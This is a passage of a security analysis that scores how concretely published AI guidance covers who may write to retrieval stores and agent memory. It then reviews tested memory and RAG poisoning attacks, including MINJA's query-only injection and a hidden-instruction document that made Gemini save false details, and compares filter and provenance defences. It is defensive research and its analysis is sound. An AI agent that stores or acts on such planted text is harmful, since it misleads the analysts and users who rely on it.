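Megas and colleagues also advise against letting any system download or run code automatically, and suggest sandboxing agents that execute code or requiring approval. This would have helped against MemoryTrap, the attack that reached Claude Code's memory through a software package. The developer in that attack approved the installation, so a sandbox, which keeps a program away from files outside its own area, would have protected better than an approval step.

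The draft by Megas and colleagues also fills a gap in MITRE ATLAS, which doesn't link its defences on access control and dataset provenance to RAG Poisoning. The draft cites both defences under data at rest, so a team that starts from the outcome "protect stored data" will find them.

A security team's own assistant falls under both Secure and Defend, which sometimes give the same measure different priorities. Backups are priority 2 for securing AI and 3 for using it in defence, though the advice is identical. Under Defend, Megas and colleagues also recommend that analysts learn to spot manipulated answers before acting on them. Of these measures, only this one could still protect an engineer after the assistant has retrieved a forged runbook.

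To recover from an incident, they suggest restoring stable versions of the model and "potentially even previous dataset versions". If an index or memory has been poisoned, restoring the earlier data matters most, because the model hasn't changed.

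## How do the recommendations compare, and how concrete are they?

NIST's general catalogue, SP 800-53, has the most testable wording on write control, although NIST wrote it for information systems in general. NIST's AI publications have the least testable wording, because they set goals for a live store but give detailed advice only for training data. OWASP's lists and MITRE ATLAS fall in between. They name mechanisms, such as scanning a memory before the agent saves it, but leave the team to decide which sources to trust, for how long and on whose approval.

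### One assistant with four sources

Suppose the security team now runs a single assistant that answers questions from runbooks and also triages alerts. Text reaches it from four sources:

- **A commercial threat feed.** Every day the supplier delivers internet addresses, file fingerprints and descriptions linked to known attacks.
- **The procedure wiki.** Staff write and edit the runbooks there.
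- **Incident tickets.** Analysts paste log lines into them, and some of those lines contain text that an attacker chose, such as the username in a failed login.
- **The agent's notes.** When the agent closes an alert, it saves a short note with the reason.

The wiki, the feed and the log go into a retrieval store through connectors, and the agent's notes go into its memory. The wiki might have thirty authors, all of them employees. The feed comes from one supplier but has an unknown number of contributors. Anyone on the internet can put text into the log. The agent is the only author of its notes, but much of their content comes from the other three sources.

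### Four levels of concreteness

The table shows what each level means, using one control (provenance) and one kind of entry (the agent's notes). The example sentences are invented.

| Level | Meaning | Example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Control not mentioned | "The assistant should answer within ten seconds." |
| 1 | Goal only | "Notes should come from trustworthy sources." |
| 2 | Mechanism named | "Record the source of each note." |
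| 3 | Requirement with a pass or fail result | "Verify that the store rejects any note without the number of the ticket that prompted it." |

Two assessors could reach opposite verdicts on the level 2 sentence, even though it looks almost as strict as the level 3 one. One might accept "triage agent" as the source of a note, while the other expects the name of the person who sent the ticket. A tester can check the level 3 sentence by trying to save a note without a ticket number and seeing whether the store rejects it.

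The level measures only how easily someone can check a sentence, so a false note with a valid ticket number would pass the level 3 test.

### The scores

Each score rates the strongest wording in a column that a team could apply to a retrieval store or to agent memory. Three rules settle the awkward cases:

- A mechanism that its publisher limits to something else, such as training data or text at query time, counts as a goal, because the team has to extend it.
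- If a document covers only part of a control, the score is for that part.
- A general control counts if a team can put its own store within the control's scope.

The first column shows scores for two 2025 OWASP entries, LLM08 on vectors and LLM04 on poisoning. OWASP replaced both in August 2026, so a team citing the new edition should score LLM05:2026 and LLM09:2026 from scratch.

The agentic column combines OWASP's threat guide with ASI06. The score in the ATLAS column is for Memory Hardening, and the NIST AI column includes the draft Cyber AI Profile. The SP 800-53 column doesn't include anything from NIST's overlays yet because the only published outline is for predictive AI.

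Unlike the other columns, the AISVS column allows only two scores. A control scores 3 if the standard covers it and 0 if it doesn't, because OWASP admits only requirements that an assessor can confirm. Two cells have a score because a known requirement in version 1.0 relates to the control. The other four instead name the chapter to check in the locked text.

| Write control | LLM Top 10 (2025) | Agentic guidance | AISVS 1.0 | ATLAS (memory) | NIST AI guidance | SP 800-53 | Row total without AISVS |
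|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writer authorisation | 1: "access" might include writing | 1: least privilege, undefined for writes | 3: agents' credentials rotate | 3: checks user, tenant, agent and session | 1: permissions should fit the agent's role | 3: enforced limits on changes | 9 |
| Source authentication and provenance | 2: inventory of data origins | 2: source for every update | Chapter 8 | 2: source and history of updates | 1: mechanisms for training data only | 3: SR-4, outside the moderate baseline | 10 |
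| Content checks before storage | 2: extraction that exposes hidden text | 3: scan all writes before commit | 3: screen tool responses | 2: guardrails | 1: filters at query time | 3: validate the inputs the team names | 11 |
| Separation | 2: partitions between groups | 2: sessions, namespaces, agent's own output | Chapter 8 | 2: tenant and session boundaries | 1: separates models, not entries | 3: approved information flows | 10 |
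| Tamper protection and logging | 1: audits at no set interval | 2: memory logs, cryptographic validation | Chapter 12 | 2: audit of reads and writes | 1: monitor what AI systems do | 3: integrity tools, protected logs | 9 |
| Expiry, versioning and rollback | 2: version control only | 2: all three, without time limits | Chapter 8 | 2: retention rules and rollback | 1: perhaps restore earlier data | 3: backup and recovery, no expiry | 10 |
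| Column total | 10 | 12 | 6, with four cells open | 13 | 6 | 18 | 59 |

Row totals run only from 9 to 11 out of a possible 15, and changing one or two cells would reorder them, so the table doesn't show that any of the six controls is much better described than the rest. Column totals run from 6 to 18 out of a possible 18, so the amount of checkable wording depends mostly on the document.

SP 800-53's full marks are weak evidence that it suits an agent. The triage agent's false note about the approved scanner would pass the authorisation, validation and integrity controls on which those marks are based.

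### Where a second reader might score differently

The SP 800-53 column is the easiest to dispute. Its score of 18 assumes that the team has listed its index and memory as things the controls apply to, a decision NIST leaves open. The catalogue has no control for retrieval stores or agent memory, so a strict reader could give every row level 0 ("not mentioned"), for a total of 0.

On a more generous reading, the tasks for protecting training data in NIST's AI guidance would also apply to a runbook index. Authorisation, provenance, content checks and tamper protection would then each rise to at least 2, and the column would reach 10.

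The total for the LLM list depends on which entries a reader counts. A developer who reads only the entry on vectors would lower provenance to 1 and versioning to 0, for a total of 7. Someone who reads both entries might raise tamper protection to 2, because version control also helps expose manipulation.

Two scores of 3 are borderline. ASI06 requires a scan of every memory write but sets no standard for the scanner. MITRE names the boundaries that an authorisation check should enforce but offers this as advice to defenders. If both scores fell to 2, the agentic guidance would have 11 points and ATLAS would have 12. The gap between them is too small to rank one above the other.

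The AISVS column includes a rule on rotating credentials, but that rule doesn't determine what their rightful holder may write. A reader could therefore decide that it isn't writer authorisation and look in chapter 5 instead.

### Reading has more precise rules than writing

The difference is clearest in logging. In LLM08:2025, OWASP calls for "detailed immutable logs of retrieval activities". A tester could check this by running a search, finding its log entry and trying to alter it, so the recommendation would score 3 if the control being scored were about reading. LLM08:2025 has no equivalent recommendation for writes.

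The older draft standard for language models also deals more with leaks than with writing. In *V4. Model Memory and Storage*, requirement 4.1 is meant to stop one user's earlier prompts from appearing in another user's conversation, and 4.3 deals with leaks from internal knowledge bases. Only half of 4.2, the clause about injecting false records, is about writing.

RAND's control on agent memory calls for disabling, encrypting or purging what the agent has stored so that nobody can retrieve it. RAND says this reduces exposure of private data and reuse of dangerous queries and old tool outputs. Purging also limits how long a poisoned note persists, but the control mainly addresses what stored memory might reveal.

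Part of the reason may be that security teams usually classify data by how secret it is. TechTarget's *CISO's guide to vector database security* advises governing embeddings according to the sensitivity and business value of the information behind them. A team that looked only at sensitivity would give the runbook for stolen passwords a low grade because it contains nothing secret, yet a forged version could lead an analyst to leave an intruder's account open. Business value could cover that risk, and a team could make it explicit by giving each source separate grades for the harm if somebody reads it and the harm if somebody changes it.

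### Memory has better coverage than retrieval stores

The ATLAS column totals 13 points because of a mitigation that applies only to agents' persistent state. For a RAG assistant without memory, the total would be about 3, all from the red-teaming entry, where MITRE lists source authorisation, provenance and content validation as things to improve after a test.

By contrast, all 10 points in the LLM list are for retrieval stores, and its 2025 entries have no advice on agent memory.

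If a team combined the best wording for each control from the AI-specific documents other than the AISVS, agent memory would score 14 points out of 18 and a retrieval store would score 10. Applying ASI06's memory guidelines to the store's index as well would raise the store's score to 12. That extension seems reasonable because ASI06 also covers poisoned RAG stores.

Timing probably explains some of this, since later documents could draw on more research about persistent attacks. OWASP published the retrieval entry for its 2025 list, ASI06 dates from December 2025, and MITRE rewrote Memory Hardening in July 2026.

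For the team's assistant, the AI-specific guidance is fuller for the notes than for the wiki, even though the wiki is easier to protect because known employees write it and its pages change slowly.

### Agreements, contradictions and silences

All three organisations want a record of where data came from, and all three expect some attacks to succeed. They differ on text from unknown sources. OWASP's LLM list and ASI06 limit a store to trusted sources, while NIST's development practices ask organisations to document when provenance is unknown. Limiting tickets to trusted sources would exclude the log lines that analysts need, so the team has to follow NIST's approach there. It can still limit the wiki to trusted sources.

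Advice on old memories also conflicts. RAND recommends purging stored memory once it is no longer needed, while MITRE recommends keeping a history with known-good versions, which lets a team roll back and trace a bad write. A team could satisfy both by removing expired notes from the memory the agent searches and keeping copies for investigators in a restricted archive with its own deletion date. The archive must also comply with any legal duty to erase personal data.

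OWASP's advice to have other agents validate a memory conflicts with NIST's warning about detectors based on language models. If no database can confirm a claim, a person needs to check it or it has to stay out of decisions.

None of the AI-specific documents in the five scored columns specifies who may declare a source trusted, sets an expiry period, or requires a person to approve routine memory writes. Their provenance measures also assume that each entry has one origin, which is often false for a ticket.

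### What the documents offer for each source

The table applies the advice to the four sources.

| Document | Threat feed | Procedure wiki | Incident tickets | Agent's notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Top 10 (2025) | Use a verified supplier; list the feed in a data inventory | Validate pages before indexing; keep versions | Extract hidden text; validate every ticket | No advice |
| Agentic guidance | Allow only authenticated, curated sources | The same, with domains kept apart | Keep low-trust input out of decisions | Scan, record the source, expire unverified notes |
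| AISVS 1.0 | Check chapters 2 and 8 | Check chapter 8; the ASVS covers the wiki's own security | Screen tool responses for injections | Rotate the agent's credentials |
| ATLAS | Filter what searches return; test with planted entries | The same | The same; block imitation search results | Authorise, trace, audit and roll back writes |
| NIST AI guidance | Test again after connecting the feed | Protect the connector's settings | Let a model without write permission read the ticket | Log the agent's actions; involve a person in major decisions |
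| SP 800-53 | Accept only named sources and formats | Approve changes; fingerprint approved pages | Bar ticket text from the runbook index | Limit the agent's account; log writes; keep backups |

In every column the team still has choices to make before anyone can configure the system.

### Decisions about the threat feed

A digital signature on each delivery proves only that the supplier sent it. The team therefore has to ask the supplier whether it labels its own analysts' findings separately from outside contributions, and whether the connector can preserve those labels.

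People can't review a feed of 50,000 entries a day by hand, since spending one minute on each would take more than 800 hours. Automated checks can reject malformed entries or stop an import that is ten times its usual size, but an entry that wrongly describes an attacker's server as harmless looks like any other.

The most useful decision is probably what the feed is allowed to influence. The team could let a feed entry raise an alert's priority but never lower it or close the alert. A poisoned entry would then mostly waste analysts' time on false alarms, though an attacker could still exploit this by causing a flood of them. Without this rule, one false entry could hide an intrusion.

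The team also needs an expiry period for entries. Internet addresses change hands, so a correct entry can point to an innocent company within months. A short period would make sense for addresses and a longer one for file fingerprints, because a fingerprint always refers to the same file.

### Decisions about the procedure wiki

The existing advice fits the wiki best, because SP 800-53 has one control for approving changes and another for detecting unapproved ones, and the team knows who should have edit rights.

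A team connecting a wiki to an assistant first has to decide which pages count as runbooks, since the wiki also holds meeting notes and abandoned drafts. It then has to decide whether the connector imports every edit or only approved versions. If it imports every edit, a reviewer sees a bad change only after the assistant has started using it. If it imports only approved versions, the assistant may answer from an old procedure while a correction waits for review.

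Emergencies make this harder, because an engineer who finds at night that a runbook is wrong needs to fix it for colleagues straight away. The team could let such an edit go live with a visible "unreviewed" label and have the store drop it after 24 hours unless a second person approves it. An attacker with a stolen account could publish edits the same way, so the team might exclude runbooks that contain destructive commands from this exception.

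Deletion needs a rule too. When staff withdraw a runbook, somebody must make sure its chunks are deleted from the index, or the assistant may keep recommending it.

### Decisions about incident tickets

Suppose an intruder tries to log in with a username that reads "approved scanner, no follow-up needed". The login fails and the server records the username. An analyst, Anna, pastes the log line into a ticket and adds her own conclusion. The ticket system correctly shows Anna as the author, although she wrote only part of the text.

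A single provenance label for the whole ticket will be wrong, because "employee" would give the intruder's words Anna's standing and "outsider" would take that standing away from her conclusion. The team would need to label fields or passages separately, with pasted logs in their own field. The ingestion program would then have to keep those labels when it splits the ticket into chunks, and avoid mixing text with different labels in one chunk.

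This separation won't be perfect, because Anna may quote the username in her conclusion, but the conclusions field would still contain far less attacker-written text than the raw logs.

The team can also decide not to index raw logs, but analysts could then no longer ask the assistant about similar log lines in older incidents. A compromise is to keep logs in a second index that the assistant searches only when an analyst asks about a particular incident. The agent wouldn't search it when deciding whether to close an alert.

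### Decisions about the agent's notes

ASI06 and Memory Hardening cover how to scan, trace and roll back a note, but not how much weight it should have when the next alert arrives.

For example, the agent closes an alert because a ticket described a machine as an approved scanner, and saves that reason. The next day it closes a similar alert, cites the first note and saves a second. After ten days it has ten notes that agree, all based on one ticket. An agent or analyst who counts the notes would think the claim was well established.

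The team could require the software to trace each note to its original source and count sources instead of notes. The ten notes would then count as one unverified claim by an outsider. This works only if every note lists the IDs of the tickets and notes the agent relied on. ASI06's rule against automatically re-ingesting the agent's output is a step toward this, but it doesn't define "trusted memory".

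The team also has to decide what happens to the ten notes when they learn the ticket was false. Deleting the ticket won't remove the notes. With source identifiers, the software can find every dependent note and reopen the alerts that the agent closed because of them. Reopening the alerts matters more than deleting, since the intruder may still be active.

### What should a Top 10 contain?

IronCore Labs, a security vendor, welcomed the new vector entry (LLM08:2025) in the 2025 edition of the LLM list but said it doesn't go into the specific harms, the ways things can go wrong or the amount of unmonitored "shadow data" (copies of company data that nobody keeps track of). The entry's four measures also lack detail, since none of them specifies who may write to a retrieval store.

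IronCore Labs also gave the usual reply, that a Top 10 is meant to "shine a light on the risks", not to supply blueprints. Infosecurity Magazine describes the lists as a way to help professionals improve and prioritise their security. Michael Bargury of Zenity, quoted in OWASP's 2026 announcement, says the high rank of Excessive Agency shows enterprises where to start. In keeping with this division of labour, OWASP covers requirements in the AISVS and enforcement while an agent runs in the Agent Control Standard.

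The reply is convincing about the ranking. A list of ten risks that also specified database permissions, review periods and log formats would be too long for many of its intended readers and would go out of date sooner.

OWASP's mitigations are less convincing. It advertises "actionable mitigations" in the 2026 edition and calls its guide to agentic threats a "practical, and actionable reference", but the trusted-source rule does not fit that description for any team that runs a helpdesk inbox.

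The reply also depends on there being a standard that the list can leave design to. OWASP had no finished AI standard for most of the 2025 edition's life, but version 1.0 of the AISVS now fills that role.

Even so, a reader may have to go through several documents to find a requirement. OWASP says its guide to agentic threats relies on existing guidelines such as the LLM Top 10, and the guide leaves poisoned RAG sources to that list. Anyone who then applies the reply to the LLM list has to continue to the AISVS, which leaves the wiki's ordinary security to the ASVS and governance to NIST.

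### How far cross-references help

OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) is the most ambitious attempt to connect these documents. It maps 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls in 25 frameworks, including MITRE ATLAS, the EU AI Act, and frameworks from NIST and ISO. OWASP suggests using it to find controls for a given risk and look for gaps in coverage.

A map between these documents helps most when it links a vague recommendation to a testable one. The LLM list scores 1 on writer authorisation and SP 800-53 scores 3, so a link between them would give a developer something an assessor can check. A link from the LLM list to RAG Poisoning in ATLAS would help less, because MITRE links that entry to guardrails and red teaming, neither of which restricts who may write.

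A forged runbook could belong under three different entries in the 2026 LLM list, and each may lead to different controls, so a security team would do better to look up all three and combine the results. The team would still have to decide details the controls leave open, such as which inputs to validate.

Maintaining the cross-references is a large job. If all 51 vulnerabilities had a counterpart in all 25 frameworks, there would be 1,275 pairs to check, and the publishers revise their documents at different times. The outdated OWASP numbers in SP 800-218A are one result, and two other references have similar problems. RAND links its memory control to the ATLAS technique for prompt injection, which covers stored memories in less detail than the technique for memory poisoning does. Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source projects, has a copy of the AISVS contents list with the draft's chapter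 titles, although the links point to the folder for version 1.0.

For write access, the most useful cross-references are probably those from NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile to the two ATLAS mitigations that MITRE doesn't link to RAG Poisoning. The draft may change, so a team should record which version it used.

### Published comparisons

Other comparisons use different methods, and they answer different questions from the concreteness scores.

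According to the online guide *Framework Mapping and Comparison*, the OWASP lists describe what can go wrong, ATLAS describes how attackers make it happen, and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework provides a way to organise the response. The guide maps 30 OWASP entries to ATLAS and concludes that the three frameworks give a complete picture when used together.

That claim is too strong for the write path. The guide's three frameworks cover risks, attacks and governance, but the scores show that most of the testable wording is in SP 800-53 and the AISVS, neither of which is among the three. A team that used only the guide's frameworks would know that someone can poison its runbook index and would have a process for managing the risk, but it would still have to write its own rule for who may change a runbook.

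The Secure Controls Framework, a catalogue that maps many sets of rules onto one common list of controls, uses a more formal method. For each match to a numbered action in NIST's Generative AI Profile, it records the type of reasoning, the relationship between the two texts and a number for the strength of that relationship. For example, it matches one action to a control on documented operating procedures, with "functional" reasoning, an "intersects with" relationship and a strength of 5.

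"Intersects with" means that the two texts overlap without either containing the other. A company that has documented its procedures has therefore met at most part of NIST's action. Strength and concreteness are different measures, since two vague sentences can match perfectly. In action GV-1.3-001, for example, NIST asks organisations to consider dependencies between generative AI and other data systems when they define risk tiers. The threat feed and the wiki are such dependencies, but the action would score 1 because it doesn't specify what to do about them.

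The closest thing to an official comparison is MITRE's *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), a framework for securing systems that contain AI. It recommends evaluating the risks that AI introduces when an organisation builds it into a larger system, then selecting security controls that match the level of risk. The report gives MITRE's view, not a US government position. It dates from April 2025, before MITRE added its techniques for poisoned agent memory and OWASP published ASI06.

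Starting from the system instead of the documents suggests an order of work for the security team. The tickets and notes come first, because strangers can influence both and the agent uses them to close alerts. The wiki is equally urgent wherever a runbook contains a destructive command. The feed can come last if it can only raise an alert's priority.

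## Would following the guidance stop the attacks that have been tested?

Following the guidance would stop attacks that need direct access to a store, and attacks in which one user poisons another user's memory. It would do much less against text that arrives by a permitted route, such as an indexed email or a note the agent writes itself. Content filters catch many hidden instructions but almost no plain false statements. The strongest defence in the tests tracks where each memory came from and limits what the agent may do with it, but the researcher who designed it also ran those tests.

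### Planted documents

*PoisonedRAG* (2024) planted five malicious texts per targeted question in a store of 2,681,468 clean texts. The model gave the attacker's chosen answer to 97% of those questions, while five earlier attacks each stayed below 70%. A planted text works if it is similar enough to the question for the search to return it and convincing enough for the model to repeat its answer. The five texts planted for any one question made up fewer than two in every million, so random sampling of the store would almost certainly miss them.

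*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) cut the number of planted texts to one per question and reported better results than earlier attacks. An attacker may therefore not need a majority of the search results, which matters for defences that rely on genuine documents outvoting planted ones.

For the runbook index, writer authorisation would stop an outsider, who has no right to publish runbooks. It wouldn't stop someone with a stolen staff account, and it offers no protection where a store takes in tickets or public feeds by design. PoisonedRAG also tested paraphrasing and perplexity detection, which flags text to which a language model assigns low probability, and found neither sufficient. A perplexity check flags little in fluent, plausible text.

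### Planted memories

*AgentPoison* (2024) describes an attack on an agent's memory or knowledge base that depends on a trigger, a phrase the attacker optimises by computer. Questions containing the trigger map to their own small region of the embedding space, where the search finds the attacker's records. The researchers tested the attack on three agents and reported that it outperformed four others.

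According to *MEMSAD* (2026), a paper on detecting poisoned memories, the AgentPoison attack had a retrieval success rate of at least 80%, but the attacker needs write access to the memory store. Requiring authorisation to write would therefore block the attack. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) calls such attackers impractical because they would need the user's credentials. It also criticises a later attack that works only if the agent saves the same text hundreds of times, which simple deduplication would prevent.

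The MINJA attack, described in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025), removed the need for direct access to the agent's memory. The attacker is an ordinary user who only asks questions. The attacker adds a prompt to a question that leads the agent to write out plausible reasoning steps towards a wrong result, and the agent saves the exchange as a record of past work. The attacker then repeats the question, shortening the added prompt each time, until the saved record looks like normal use. When another user asks something similar, the agent can retrieve the record and follow its reasoning.

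*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) cites MINJA's reported results, in which more than 95% of injections reached memory and more than 70% of attacks succeeded on most datasets. It also warns that the original tests largely used idealised settings. The MINJA paper argued that moderation tools and memory sanitisation fail because each reasoning step looks harmless, but the 2026 paper found few experiments on that point.

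Authorising writers doesn't help here, since every user is allowed to ask questions. Giving each user a separate memory does help, because the attacker can then poison only their own. But this would make the security team's triage agent noticeably less useful, since part of its usefulness comes from learning from all the analysts.

### One document, several sessions later

The 2026 studies mostly assume a weaker attacker, who gets text into a document or tool result and is absent when the damage occurs. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) placed a reusable instruction in otherwise ordinary documents to make an assistant save a false memory about its user. They tested 700 combinations of document and false memory on six models.

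When the models managed their own memory, they saved between 64.2% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) and 99.8% (GPT-5.5) of the false memories about preferences or behaviour. Of the false memories meant to change what an agent does with its tools, Sonnet saved 6.5% and GPT-5.5 saved 91.5%. The way a team sets up its assistant also affects the risk. GPT-5.5 saved fewer false memories when the researchers gave it the document format and memory tools of a Claude or Gemini assistant.

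For the attack to succeed, a saved memory must also be retrieved later and influence the answer. The complete attack succeeded in 41.0% to 73.9% of the behaviour tests and 3.0% to 66.0% of the agent tests, depending on the model, when later questions were on a related subject. It succeeded in 5% or less when they were unrelated.

Pulipaka and colleagues also tried the attack on live products. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the planted memory in 24 of 25 cases, and Kimi did so in 22 of 25. The team selected these cases from attacks that had already worked, so the figures show that the method also works on real products but overstate its average success rate.

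Dash and colleagues built MPBench, a benchmark of 3,240 test cases, and ran it on two agents that used the same model. On average, 34% of the attacks reached OpenClaw's memory and 67% reached HERMES's. The gap was widest for fabricated facts that contain no instruction, such as the note about the approved scanner. OpenClaw saved 8% of these and HERMES saved 65%.

The saved fact then influenced a later session in 6% of cases on OpenClaw and 42% on HERMES. Multiplying the rates for the two steps gives an overall success rate of about 0.5% on OpenClaw and 27% on HERMES. HERMES saves more readily and loads its memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, while OpenClaw searches its memory only when the agent decides to. OWASP and MITRE both ask for checks on writes, but the test suggests that a narrower rule about what the agent should save could prevent many of these attacks.

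The memory software also affects how often an attack succeeds. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) placed one poisoned tool result in the first of several sessions and tested five memory systems, all with GPT-5.6 Luna as the model. Across the five systems, the attack affected at least one later session in 15–46% of runs. When another model rewrote the poisoned text to suit each memory system, the range rose to 30–71%.

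Four of the five systems stored the poisoned text almost every time, so the differences arose after storage. In one run the researchers inspected, Graphiti had stored the text word for word, but its search returned only short facts about relationships between things, which left out the attack. Heavy use of the memory also weakened the attacks. After about 50 harmless conversations, attacks on one system, Letta, never affected a later session, but attacks on another, Memora, still did in 45% of runs.

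### Attempts on real products

Microsoft (2026) found companies trying to plant recommendations in AI assistants. Over 60 days, it reviewed links in email traffic and identified 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies. The links were behind buttons such as "Summarize with AI". Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a prefilled prompt to write a summary and remember the company as a trusted source. The companies were real businesses, including a security vendor, and free tools exist for making such buttons.

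Microsoft's count of attempts is good evidence that people outside laboratories use the technique, but Microsoft did not measure how many attempts changed an assistant's memory. It says that effectiveness varied by assistant and over time, and that in multiple cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier in Copilot.

Google's Gemini generally does not use sensitive tools, including its memory tool, while it processes untrusted data. Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* shows how an attacker can get around this restriction. A security researcher hid instructions in a document and asked Gemini to summarise it. The summary ended with a harmless question and a condition that an ordinary reply should trigger a save. When the user replied, Gemini treated the save as the user's own request and stored false personal details.

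Google rated the risk low in both likelihood and impact. Gemini shows a notice when it saves a memory, so an attentive user could spot the change. Nassi, Cohen and Yair later included this kind of poisoning among their classes of attack on Gemini.

MPBench has a similar document-based attack that is triggered when the user agrees to something. It reached memory in 68% of cases on OpenClaw, the highest rate of any attack on that agent, and in 76% on HERMES.

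### Which write controls would have blocked these attacks?

The table gives a judgement for four of the six write controls, based on how each attack works. Few of the studies tested the controls individually.

| Attack and what the attacker could write | Writer authorisation | Source authentication and provenance | Content checks before storage | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *PoisonedRAG*: documents in the store | Yes, if only named staff can publish | Yes, if the store takes only known sources | Perplexity detection was not enough | Only if open sources have their own index |
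| *AgentPoison*: records in the memory itself | Yes | Yes, if the store rejects records without a verified source | Unclear | No |
| MINJA: questions to a shared agent | No | No, but it helps trace the record | Probably not | Yes, with one memory per user |
| Pulipaka and colleagues: a document the user opens | No | Yes, if the note keeps the document's label and the label limits its use | Sometimes | No |
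| Microsoft's promotional links: text in the user's input box | No | Only if pre-filled text gets its own label | Probably, for the wording seen so far | No |
| Gemini: an uploaded document | No | Yes, if the software traces the save to the document | Possibly | No |

Writer authorisation does not stop the attacks in four of the six rows, because a permitted user or the assistant itself does the writing. The Copilot email and the Slack AI post both got in as messages that the systems indexed by design.

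The table leaves out two controls. Tamper protection would expose records that someone inserted by bypassing the system, as in AgentPoison, but not the other poisoned memories. Expiry, versioning and rollback limit how long a bad entry lasts, but they don't keep it out.

The promotional links are a particular problem for provenance because a system that labels text by the channel it arrives on would record the pre-filled prompt as the user's own words and give it the highest trust. To avoid this, an assistant would have to treat text from a link as coming from whoever wrote the link, at least until the user has edited or confirmed it.

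### How well do content filters work?

Dash and colleagues tested four prompt-injection filters, then retrained or adapted three of them for memory poisoning. They measured false alarms on harmless examples.

| Filter | Attacks caught | False alarms | Attacks caught after retraining | False alarms after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 67.7% | 1.0% | 61.6% | 2.7% |
| CommandSans | 52.3% | 45.0% | 61.0% | 8.7% |
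| PIGuard | 38.3% | 0.3% | 47.7% | 5.3% |
| DataFilter | 23.0% | 53.3% | Not retrained | Not retrained |

If the triage agent saves 200 harmless notes a day, PromptArmor would wrongly flag about 2 of them, and CommandSans would wrongly flag about 90 before retraining. PromptArmor has the best balance between catching attacks and avoiding false flags, but it runs a large language model for each check and still misses a third of the attacks. It caught 84% of attacks with explicit signs, such as a command to remember something, and 43% of those without.

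In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) went further and tested false memory entries that showed no sign of an attack. The test used a standard benchmark of questions about past conversations and Aegis, a memory system that Karunanidhi's company develops. For each of 120 questions, a language model wrote three short, ordinary exchanges that stated a wrong fact. These 360 entries made up 1.2% of the memory. The share of correct answers fell from 85% to 30%, and the filter that screens every write rejected none of the entries.

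The same filter had caught 83.2% of hidden instructions in tool results. Karunanidhi's summary pairs this with a false-alarm rate of 1.5%, but the two figures come from different configurations. The fixed rules alone had the 1.5% rate and caught 62% of the instructions, and they caught that many only because a check for leaked passwords reacted to some of the attacks. With a language model added, the filter caught 83.2% and flagged 3.5% of harmless sentences that contained suspicious words. Two common detectors flagged 42.8% of the same harmless sentences, so a team that used them could lose many legitimate notes about security.

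A better filter probably wouldn't have caught the false statements, because the wording alone doesn't show that a number is wrong. The result supports checking claims against a separate record, such as the asset inventory, where one exists.

Stricter settings don't solve the problem either. In *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, a language model scored each memory for maliciousness, and the researcher varied the score at which the system blocked it. At the settings that let every legitimate action through, at least 26% of the disguised attacks succeeded. Reducing the success rate to below 5% meant blocking two thirds of the legitimate actions. The test used only 81 attacks and 27 legitimate actions.

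Attackers can also spread a claim over several entries. *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers* (2026) cites work in which fragments that each looked harmless got past defences that inspect one record at a time. Without a defence, poisoned memories changed 55% to 67% of answers in *MemPoison* (2026). Memory sanitisation reduced this to 27% overall, but only to 37% in the hardest group of cases. Entries that came from tools or other agents did more harm than those from user input, which supports a stricter policy for notes based on tickets.

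*MemVenom* (2026) describes an attack on web agents that remember images. Two add-on safeguards lowered its success rate, but neither eliminated the threat.

### Provenance as a score

OWASP's ASI06 suggests trust scores for memories. Karunanidhi tested this on the same poisoned memory. Aegis ranks memories by adding a weighted score for similarity to the question and a weighted score for the trustworthiness of the channel, along with smaller terms. Leaving those out:

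score = *w*ₛ × similarity + *w*ₜ × trust

The trust value is 0.7 for the user's own conversation and 0 for untrusted sources. A poisoned entry therefore outranks a genuine one if its advantage in similarity exceeds 0.7 × *w*ₜ / *w*ₛ. With the weights Aegis shipped, 0.60 for similarity (*w*ₛ) and 0.15 for trust (*w*ₜ), that threshold is 0.175. The planted statements reused the wording of the question, which gave them an advantage of 0.32, so the defence had no measurable effect.

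Karunanidhi then changed the weights to 0.45 and 0.35, which raises the margin to 0.544. The accuracy under attack rose from 30% to 47.5%. But the new weights can also bury good information, as an invented example shows:

| Entry | Similarity | Trust | Score at the new weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loosely related remark by the user | 0.50 | 0.7 | 0.225 + 0.245 = 0.470 |
| Correct answer from an outside ticket | 0.95 | 0 | 0.428 + 0 = 0.428 |

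The remark takes precedence although it barely relates to the question. When Karunanidhi planted no poison but labelled as untrusted all the memories that held the correct answers, accuracy fell from 86% to 4%. The assistant mostly said it didn't know, which is safer than a wrong answer but useless to an analyst.

Real stores would fall somewhere between these tests. Karunanidhi proposes limiting how many retrieved entries can come from untrusted sources, so that outside information neither dominates the results nor disappears from them. Aegis had not built or tested this limit when the paper came out.

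### Provenance as a limit on action

In *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, Louck instead used provenance to decide what an agent may do based on a memory. Louck tested eight models against "laundering", or disguising where content came from. This can happen when an agent summarises a ticket in its own words, when a trusted tool repeats text from outside, or when an attacker plants several entries that agree with each other.

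| Defence | Direct attacks that succeeded | Laundered attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% |
| Trust scores based on content | 0% | 68% |
| Tracing which entry came from which | 0% | 47% |
| Origin fixed when the agent saves the entry | 0% | 0% |

Trust scoring stopped every direct attack but did nothing against laundering. The design that stopped both gives each note the label of its least trusted source, however the agent rewords it. The agent may act on an untrusted claim only if two independent trusted sources confirm it or the user authorises that exact action once.

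If the triage agent used this defence, the note about the approved scanner would keep the ticket's label and couldn't close an alert by itself. The agent could still close the alert if, for example, the asset inventory and the network team's register both listed the machine. When Louck removed the origin labels, attacks succeeded as often as they did with no defence. Without the option of confirmation, attacks still failed, but the share of tasks completed fell from 96% to 77%. Removing the tamper-evident log changed neither the attack success rate nor the share of tasks completed, so the log only helps with investigation afterwards.

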